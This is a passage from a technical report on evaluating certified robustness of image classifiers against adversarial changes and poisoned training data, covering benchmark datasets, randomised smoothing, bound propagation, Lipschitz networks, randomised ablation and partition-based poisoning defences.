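CIFAR-10 leaves more room for differences at small radii. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) attributes the dataset's popularity to how quickly networks train on it, since its images are small and its training set is manageable.

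GTSRB tests what happens with many classes and few examples of each, about 910 training images per class on average compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of models from 50 to 100 cut the accuracy of the vote by a third. The same number of poisoned images also makes up a larger share of an average class than in CIFAR-10. However, GTSRB comes from video, and its training set has about 30 frames of most physical signs. Dividing these frames among several models gives them nearly the same picture, which may make their votes agree more than they would with 39,209 independent photographs.

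ImageNet is the only dataset in the table that combines full-size photographs with 1,000 classes. Of its substitutes, ImageNette reduces only the number of classes (to ten), the 64 × 64 version reduces only the resolution, and Tiny ImageNet reduces both. A good score on a substitute doesn't show that a method can handle whichever difficulty was reduced.

MNIST 1/7 is useful for checking new mathematics on a problem small enough to compute, but it is poorly suited to ranking finished defences because the best results leave little room to improve. Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% of its test images against 5,952 flipped training labels. Flipping about 6,500 of the 13,007 labels, half of each class, would erase all the information in them.

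### Why Hammoudeh and Lowd added two tables

Hammoudeh and Lowd chose the Weather and Ames tabular datasets to stand in for data such as sensor readings, in which each column has its own source. Weather has 3,012,917 training rows, 531,720 test rows and 128 features, which are used to predict the temperature on the ground. Ames has 2,637 training rows, 293 test rows and 352 features, which are used to predict house prices.

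Both tasks predict a number instead of a class, so the certificate guarantees that the prediction stays within a fixed distance of the true value. For Ames, that distance is 15% of the sale price. The ensemble predicts the median of its models' outputs, which stays below the upper limit as long as more than half of the outputs do. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so certifying the prediction reduces to counting votes between two options, above or below each limit.

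The tables also allow other kinds of model, such as decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and often work better than neural networks on tabular data. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence can use decision trees, but randomised ablation cannot easily do so because its model must cope with randomly hidden features, so they gave it linear models instead. This difference in models could explain part of the difference in results, so they repeated the comparison with linear models in both defences, and theirs still did better.

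The size of the test set also affects how precisely accuracy can be measured. Each house in the Ames test set accounts for a third of a percentage point of accuracy, and an accuracy of 65.5% has a margin of error of more than five points. On Weather, the margin would be about a tenth of a point if the rows were independent, though neighbouring records probably are not.

### Wrong labels

Even well-known test sets contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

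| Dataset | Suspicious labels | Confirmed errors | Share of the test set | Errors with a clear correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. The remaining errors are images that the five people disagreed on, or that show both of the proposed objects or neither.

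A wrong test label leaves the certificate valid but distorts certified accuracy. A mislabelled image counts as a failure at every radius if the model classifies it correctly, and as a certified success if the model predicts the same wrong label.

Mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 have too little effect to matter when methods differ by several points. In ImageNet their effect is larger than many of the differences between methods, but it changes a ranking only if the methods treat the mislabelled images differently. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking of ordinary models unchanged on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. An ImageNet comparison between certified models of very different sizes would therefore benefit from their published corrected labels.

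### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

A test image should be new to the model. Barz and Denzler used a network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR-10 test image, and one of them inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a near-copy in the training set and 39 with a near-copy elsewhere in the test set, 3.25% of the test set in total. None were exact copies, but many came from the same original photograph with a different crop or colour balance. They also cite an estimate of 8% by Recht and colleagues.

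An ordinary network made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had near-copies in the training set, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler created ciFAIR-10 by replacing these duplicates with new images from the same source. The average error across six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points, and only two networks, which had nearly equal error rates before the change, swapped ranks.

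*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing test images with near-duplicates in its large pre-training dataset barely affected its results. Because those duplicates were not from the task's own labelled training set, the finding is only weak reassurance about CIFAR-10.

Even if all 286 images were certified only because of memorisation, certified accuracy would be too high by at most 2.86 points. That is less than the gap between most defences but comparable to the 3.87% improvement of Finite Aggregation. The benefit may also differ between defences. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a near-copy reaches only one model, so it can affect only one vote. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, it reaches every model, and each can memorise its share of the image. Testing both defences on ciFAIR-10 would show whether this matters, without retraining, because the training set is unchanged.

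### Choosing data for a claim

A dataset supports a claim only if the claim could fail on it. This gives a different choice for each kind of claim:

- **The defence beats an earlier one.** Use the earlier paper's datasets and at least one on which neither defence is close to perfect or close to guessing.
- **It resists small changes.** Use CIFAR-10 or something harder, because almost any defence passes on MNIST.
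- **It resists poisoning when examples are scarce.** Use GTSRB, and report how many images of each class each model receives.
- **It works on large photographs with many classes.** Use full-resolution ImageNet, and state how many test images were certified.
- **It protects against a dishonest data source.** Use a table whose columns really come from separate sources, and treat pixels as a supplement.
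- **A new proof gives tighter certificates.** Start with a problem like MNIST 1/7, where an exact answer may be within reach, then add CIFAR-10 to show what the proof costs at a larger size.

If the claimed advantage on CIFAR-10 is below about three points, the evaluator should repeat the test on ciFAIR-10 before attributing it to the defence.

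## Certifying against changes to a test image

After choosing a threat model and a dataset, the evaluator computes a certificate for each test image. The usual procedure is randomised smoothing for ℓ2 changes, bound propagation for ℓ∞ changes, and randomised ablation for changes to a limited number of pixels. Each procedure has settings that limit the radii it can certify, however good the classifier is.

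### Randomised smoothing

The classifier of Cohen and colleagues takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian, which means an independent random number for each brightness value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f is the network that labels each copy, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + ε) = c is highest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

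If that label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then g returns it for every change of ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the input moves. Among all classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the noisy copies of x, the worst one has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the noise to fall on the near side, this boundary must lie 1.28σ, or 0.64, away from x. An attacker who moves the input by 0.64 towards the boundary lands exactly on it, where the vote is tied. In general, after a change δ the top label keeps a probability of at least

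Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for every longer change some base classifier with the same shares would fail.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate p. The procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to pick a candidate label. It then classifies N fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many receive that label. The copies must be fresh because reusing the first sample would tend to make the count too high. A standard confidence interval for proportions (Clopper–Pearson) turns the count into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the bound is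 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. If 9,000 of 10,000 do, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and the image counts as a failure at every radius. This happens when two labels are nearly tied or when the votes spread over many classes. An image with 45% of the votes for one label and at most 10% for any other receives no certificate, because the procedure assumes that all remaining votes could go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues give a more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up. At σ = 0.5, the formula would give this image a certified radius of 0.29, but the evaluator would also have to estimate p_B.

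Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it, but the classifier may abstain in either case. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when classifying with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions more frequent by moving the input to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be almost tied. A smoothing certificate therefore rules out a wrong answer within that radius, but the classifier may still abstain.

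### The largest radius that sampling allows

Even if all N copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/N), which is slightly below 1. This puts a ceiling on the radius. For α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies N | Highest possible bound on p | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
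| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Ten times as much computation raises the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ. The certified accuracy curve drops abruptly to zero at that radius, so a zero in a results table may be due to the number of samples rather than a weakness in the classifier.

The ceiling is also a quick check on published numbers. Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0. With their stated settings, σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91, so the entry should probably be σ = 1.

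More noise raises the maximum radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognise. In the same summary, clean accuracy is 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The best results at small and large radii therefore come from different classifiers, but a deployed system has to use a single σ.

Using one GPU, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. That comes to about 42 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set and 15 hours for their ImageNet sample.

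### Smoothing results since 2025

Smoothing works only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, and Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. Later defences clean the image before classifying it, using a denoiser that is often a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f.

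But a denoised image differs slightly from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) measured this distance on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grows with σ. They then searched for the noise that made the classifier most likely to misclassify the denoised image, and trained the classifier further on those images. The table shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

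| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Best earlier result in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 69.6% (75.2%) | 74.9% (84.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% (75.2%) | 63.4% (80.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 54.6% (75.2%) | 51.9% (80.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% (75.2%) | 42.8% (72.8%) |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% (79%) | 68% (76%) |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% (79%) | 59% (76%) |
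| ImageNet | 2.0 | 40% (68%) | 39% (67%) |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 29% (68%) | 22% (67%) |

They used α = 0.001 and N = 10,000, with σ up to 1. They certified 500 random CIFAR-10 images but only 100 from ImageNet. A certified accuracy of 64% on 100 images has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the table does not establish the five-point lead at radius 1.0. At the two smaller radii on CIFAR-10, the 2019 classifiers of Salman and colleagues still have higher certified accuracy.

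Hedayatnia and colleagues' smaller N makes large radii harder to certify. With σ = 1, an image can be certified at a radius of 3.0 only if at most three of 10,000 copies, or about 100 of 100,000, receive another label. Some images that failed at this radius might therefore pass with the usual 100,000 copies. N = 10,000 has nevertheless become common. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also uses it on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, and reports certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

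### Passing intervals through a network

Bound propagation certifies a prediction without random sampling. It starts from the range of values that each input number can take within an ℓ∞ radius ε, then calculates layer by layer the range that each neuron can reach. If the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the final range, no change within ε can alter the prediction.

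This example of the calculation uses an invented network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Each neuron is followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is h₁ for class A and h₂ for class B, and the input is x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.3.

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
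| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.3 |

For ε = 0.1, class A leads by at least 0.2, which certifies the prediction. For ε = 0.2, the range of h₁ − h₂ includes negative numbers, so there is no certificate, even though the prediction is safe. The calculation combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, but these cannot occur together because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is low and h₂ is largest when x₁ is high. Intervals certify this input for ε below 0.15, although the true limit is 0.3.

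A complete verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem into cases. At ε = 0.2, h₂ is the only neuron whose ReLU input can be either positive or negative. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the difference is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Class A wins in both cases, so the prediction is certified.

A real network may have thousands of such undecided neurons, too many for a verifier to check every combination. Modern verifiers therefore calculate quick approximate bounds for each case and split a case further only if its bounds are inconclusive, a method known as branch and bound. They also need a time limit, and an image they cannot decide within it counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy depends partly on the speed of the computer.

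Verification time is usually limited to 1,000 seconds per image. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that a 100-second limit was enough to identify the same best configurations on CIFAR-10. For one training method, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed 250 seconds per image.

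### Training for tight bounds

A verifier can certify little about a network trained in the usual way, or even one trained to resist attacks. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) ran a verifier on adversarially trained networks, and it could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit. Developers therefore train networks specifically to have tight bounds.

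The basic method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. At each training step, the developer passes intervals through the network as in the table above, takes the worst scores that the intervals allow, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error at those scores. Networks trained with tighter approximations usually have lower certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the training objective, which make it hard to optimise.

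Training purely on intervals reduces clean accuracy a lot, because it penalises the network for combinations of values that can never occur together. Newer methods reduce this penalty. SABR calculates intervals only for a small box around the most harmful input found by an attack, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the error on attacked images and the error from intervals. Neither objective is a true upper bound on the worst-case error, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

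*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. It then trains a second network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, and adds the interval error as in MTL-IBP.

### Customary ℓ∞ radii and current results

Researchers report ℓ∞ results at a few fixed radii: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. A radius of 0.3 lets the attacker turn a black pixel dark grey, but most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so the digit stays readable. The CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about a tenth of MNIST's 0.3 but much harder to certify.

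The table compares AD-CERT with plain IBP, using the IBP results of Mao and colleagues. The last column gives AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, certified | AD-CERT, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.53% | 99.25% | 98.55% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.98% | 98.85% | 94.64% |
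| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 65.08% | 79.21% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.84% | 53.69% | 36.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 28.19% | 40.06% | 31.14% |

Melis and colleagues ran a seven-layer convolutional network and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the full test or validation sets.

The certificates are close to exact for these networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better verifier could add less than one point. Any larger improvement would have to come from the network itself. The teacher reached 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under attack but had almost no certified accuracy. Making its successor certifiable lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by about five.

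Newer training methods have added eight or nine points to IBP's results at the smaller radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but only about half a point at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues tuned older and newer methods with equal effort and likewise concluded that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also improved MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by about two points. If that gain is measured from Mao and colleagues' 27.73%, MTL-IBP would be ahead of AD-CERT there.

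Published results of this kind may be slightly too high. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen's team chose settings using held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing can compete at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, 2/255, which an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 also covers. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at radius 0.5, so that result also holds at 2/255. It is not far below AD-CERT's 65.1%, although it comes from 500 images and holds only with high probability. At 8/255 the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 25% at 1.75, well below AD-CERT's 35.8%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also reports only small ℓ∞ radii with smoothing and attributes them to known theoretical limits.

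### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A third kind of certificate comes from limiting how fast a network's scores can change. A score function F is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most L × r. With ℓ2 distances on both sides, the gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 × L × r. If the top score leads by m, the prediction is certified up to

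R = m / (√2 L).

For L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Calculating it takes a single run of the network, without noisy copies or a verifier, and the result has no failure probability.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, points out that almost every standard network without attention layers is Lipschitz. But the constant is usually unknown or far too large. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, this bound is about a million, which makes the certified radius negligible. Developers therefore restrict each layer so that it cannot stretch distances, for example by using only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input. They must then train the network to separate the classes by a wide enough margin despite this restriction.

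Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks up to a billion parameters and outperforms earlier ones at every radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, except at 108/255 on CIFAR-10. There, an older network called AOL leads with 49.0%, at a clean accuracy of 71.6%. Smoothing does considerably better, with about 63% at the larger radius of 0.5. A Lipschitz network still suits a system that must certify every input as it arrives, because it avoids the thousands of runs per image that smoothing needs.

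The approach also works for ℓ∞. SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than any other method in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. At 2/255 it certifies 56.94%, eight points less than AD-CERT.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine Gaussian noise with layers of limited Lipschitz constant. They report certifying 56.7% of CIFAR-10 and 55.6% of ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, both lower than the figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues. At the same σ, they report 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, which is 8σ. Certifying that radius by counting votes would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes. Their paper also derives a Lipschitz certificate, a quarter of the gap between the top two average scores, which has no such limit,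 so readers need to know which certificate produced each figure. The baselines also look doubtful, because the same table lists 0% for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

### Randomised ablation

Gaussian noise is a poor defence against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Levine and Feizi instead make copies of the image with most of it hidden. Each copy keeps k of the d pixels, chosen at random, and marks the rest as missing. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to these copies.

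The base classifier has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encode a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black becomes (0, 1) and white (1, 0), and they use (0, 0) for a missing pixel. Colour pixels have six numbers instead of three. Marking missing pixels with the average brightness of the training images worked almost as well.

The certificate rests on a counting argument. Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is identical to the copy made from the original image, and so is its label. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can receive a different label. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels from d, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid all the changed pixels. The share of copies that the attacker can influence is therefore

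Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

In the worst case, all of these copies had voted for the top label and now vote for a single rival. The prediction is still safe if the top label's probability p satisfies

p − Δ > 1/2.

On MNIST, d is 784. With k = 45 and ρ = 8, the formula can be written as a product of eight fractions:

C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) = (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62

This gives Δ ≈ 0.38, so a certificate for eight pixels requires the top label's probability to exceed about 0.88. As with smoothing, the evaluator estimates a lower bound on p from random copies.

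Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing σ. Keeping more pixels makes the copies easier to classify, but each changed pixel appears in more of them. Once Δ reaches one half, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. The accuracies and medians in the table come from Levine and Feizi, and the largest possible certificate follows from the formula.

| Pixels kept on MNIST | Accuracy | Copies affected by one changed pixel | Largest possible certificate | Median certificate |
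|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 2.6% | 26 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 5.7% | 11 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 12.8% | 5 pixels | 4 pixels |

The best median on CIFAR-10 was seven pixels, with k = 75 and a clean accuracy of 78.3%. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels, with k = 1,000, so that each copy showed only 2% of the image. Accuracy was 61%, and the misclassified images pull the median down. Among correctly classified images the median was 33, just below the largest possible value of 34. Many of those images might therefore withstand more changes than can be certified with k = 1,000.

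Levine and Feizi used N = 10,000 and α = 0.05, a failure probability 50 times the one Cohen and colleagues used. Repeating the certification on MNIST and ImageNet with N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 did not change the medians. The ImageNet results come from 400 images.

### Tighter pixel certificates and Box-NN

Jia and colleagues (2022) kept the same kind of classifier but analysed the worst case more precisely with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result closely related to the argument behind Gaussian smoothing. According to Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, this raised the median on MNIST from eight to ten.

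Pal and colleagues replaced voting with Box-NN, a classifier that stores a collection of labeled boxes. Each box specifies a range of brightness for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range. The classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

Changing one pixel alters the distance to any box by at most one. Suppose an image is 20 pixels from the nearest box, labelled 3, and 47 pixels from the nearest box with any other label. After 13 changes, the first distance is at most 33 and the second at least 34, so the prediction remains 3. After 14 changes, the distances could be 34 and 33, so the prediction could change. The certificate covers any number of changes below half the difference between the two original distances. It is deterministic and needs no samples.

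Box-NN reached a median of 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the median was 22, compared with 16 for randomised ablation. Box-NN's advantage is at larger radii, and some settings of the older defences certify more images when the attacker can change only a few pixels. Pal and colleagues tested only these two datasets and report that good boxes are harder to learn for more complicated images. This is plausible, because objects in photographs can vary in position and colour, and a fixed range for each pixel suits centred digits much better.

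### When the changed pixels are adjacent

Patch certificates cover a special case of the ℓ0 threat model in which the attacker may change many pixels, but only in one region, as with a sticker on an object. They guarantee that the prediction stays the same wherever the attacker places one patch of a given size and whatever the patch shows.

Restricting the attacker in this way makes much larger certificates possible. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels. If each copy keeps 128 pixels chosen at random, about 97% of the copies contain at least one pixel of the patch, and no certificate is possible. If each copy instead keeps a vertical band four pixels wide, it still keeps 128 pixels, but there are only 32 possible bands, including those that wrap around from the right edge to the left. The patch can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, or 25%.

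Running the classifier once on each of the 32 bands gives a deterministic certificate. The patch can switch at most eight votes from the leading label to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is enough to certify the prediction.

A certificate for any 25 pixels would also cover every 5 × 5 patch, but a certificate for a 5 × 5 patch does not cover 25 scattered pixels. In the band example, eight changed pixels spaced four columns apart would touch all 32 bands. A certificate for one patch also does not cover two smaller patches with the same total area. The evaluator should therefore state the size, shape and number of patches, and should not list patch results beside pixel counts as if they were comparable.

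## Certifying against poisoned training data

Evasion certificates apply to a network with fixed parameters, but a poisoning attack changes the parameters. Nobody can retrain on every possible poisoned dataset, so most defences train many models on small parts of the data. A poisoned image can then affect only a few of them. Other methods analyse a single training run and bound the models it could produce.

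### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

Levine and Feizi's defence works as follows:

1. Assign each training image to one of k partitions. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the partition number.
2. Train one classifier on each partition, without using anything from the other partitions.
3. Let every classifier vote on the test image and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one with the smaller class number wins.
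4. Halve the gap between the top two labels to obtain the certificate.

An image's partition depends only on the image itself, so adding, deleting or reordering other images does not change it. Inserting or deleting one image therefore changes exactly one partition and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. An attacker can easily work out the pixel sums and target a chosen classifier with each poisoned image, but the certificate already assumes the most effective targeting possible.

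If the leading label c has n(c) votes, the certificate is

r = ⌊ ( n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of { n(c′) + [c′ < c] } ) / 2 ⌋,

where [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival has the smaller class number and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose 250 classifiers cast 120 votes for class 3, 99 for class 1 and 31 for other classes. Class 1 would win a tie, so the certificate is (120 − 99 − 1) / 2 = 10. Ten changes can at worst bring the vote to 110 against 109, and an eleventh could reverse it. The tie rule makes no difference here, because half of 21 also rounds down to 10. But if the vote were 120 to 100, ten changes could produce a tie at 110, which class 1 would win, so the certificate would be 9. If the rival were class 7 instead, class 3 would win that tie and the certificate would be 10.

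An altered image counts as two changes, so a certificate of ten covers only five altered images. A flipped label normally counts as two as well, but here the pixel sum determines an image's partition and doesn't depend on the label. A relabelled image therefore stays in its partition and affects only one classifier, so the certificate covers ten flipped labels.

### Why training has to be repeatable

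The proof compares a training run on clean data with one on poisoned data, and assumes that every classifier with an unchanged partition is identical in both. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the initial parameters are random and the result depends on the order of the images. If the classifiers were trained in turn and shared one random number generator, a single inserted image could change the random numbers for every later classifier, which could change any number of votes.

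Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each partition by their pixel values before training and use the partition number as each classifier's random seed. A single seed for all classifiers would also be valid, but different seeds make the classifiers' errors less alike, which improves the vote.

Information can also leak between partitions in less obvious ways. The published training recipe that Levine and Feizi adopted rescales images with constants calculated from the whole training set, even for a model that trains on a small part of it. They recalculated these constants for each partition, because otherwise one poisoned image would have slightly changed the input to every classifier and invalidated the certificates. Anyone reusing the defence should check for similar leaks, such as a learning rate tuned on the full training set.

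### When the attacker can only change labels

If the images are trustworthy, every classifier can learn from all of them, as long as it uses only the labels in its own partition. Levine and Feizi first train one network on the images without their labels. For MNIST, the network learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated. It then converts each image into a list of features, and each partition's classifier only has to learn which features go with which label. All the classifiers share this network, so adding more of them does not increase the compute needed to train it.

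Shared features make a large difference when labels are scarce. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each classifier receives about 50 labelled images. Classifiers trained on those images alone average 23% accuracy, compared with 76% for classifiers that use the shared features. The shared features therefore let Levine and Feizi divide the labels among many more classifiers before the vote becomes inaccurate.

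If the images are trusted, the training set can also be divided more evenly. Levine and Feizi sort all the training images by pixel values and assign them to partitions in turn. Flipping labels does not change this order, but inserting one image near the start of the list would shift every later image into a different partition. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee if the attacker can add any images. It suits an organisation's own photographs labelled by strangers, but not images gathered from the web.

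### Choosing the number of partitions

With k classifiers, no certificate can exceed k/2. More partitions raise this limit but leave each classifier with less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's medians for both versions of the defence. A dash means they report no result.

| Dataset | Partitions | Median, inserted or deleted images | Median, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, label-only version |
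|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 485 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 124 | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 392 | 89.0% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 25 | 97.1% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 50 | 96.8% |
| GTSRB | 200 | – | 99 | 96.3% |
| GTSRB | 400 | – | 176 | 95.8% |

Later defences took the best medians for inserted or deleted images as their starting point. The earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues reached a median of 175 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

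The medians of 25 and 50 flipped labels, from votes of 50 and 100 classifiers, are slightly higher than the formula allows. Even a unanimous vote of 50 gives a certificate of only 24 for any label except class 0, because 25 changed votes could produce a tie with a lower-numbered class. The published medians are probably the smallest attack size at which certified accuracy falls below one half. This report defines the median as the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is still at least one half, so every median in the table would then be one too high.

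A median can also be a poor guide to the best number of partitions. On CIFAR-10, 50 partitions have a higher median than 250 and certify slightly more images against ten changes (46.4% against 44.3%). Against 20 changes, however, 250 partitions certify 34.0% of images and 50 partitions only 19.4%. An evaluator should therefore choose the number of partitions for the size of attack that matters, and also report clean accuracy, which falls from 70.2% with 50 partitions to 55.7% with 250.

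### Letting each image reach several classifiers

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned image has the worst possible effect, moving one vote from the leading label to its rival. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* obtains a tighter bound by training several classifiers on each image. The method splits the training set into k × d small parts, uses a fixed rule to copy each part into d of k × d overlapping subsets, and trains one classifier on each subset. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, each classifier trains on about 1/k of the data, and each image can influence 1/k of the classifiers.

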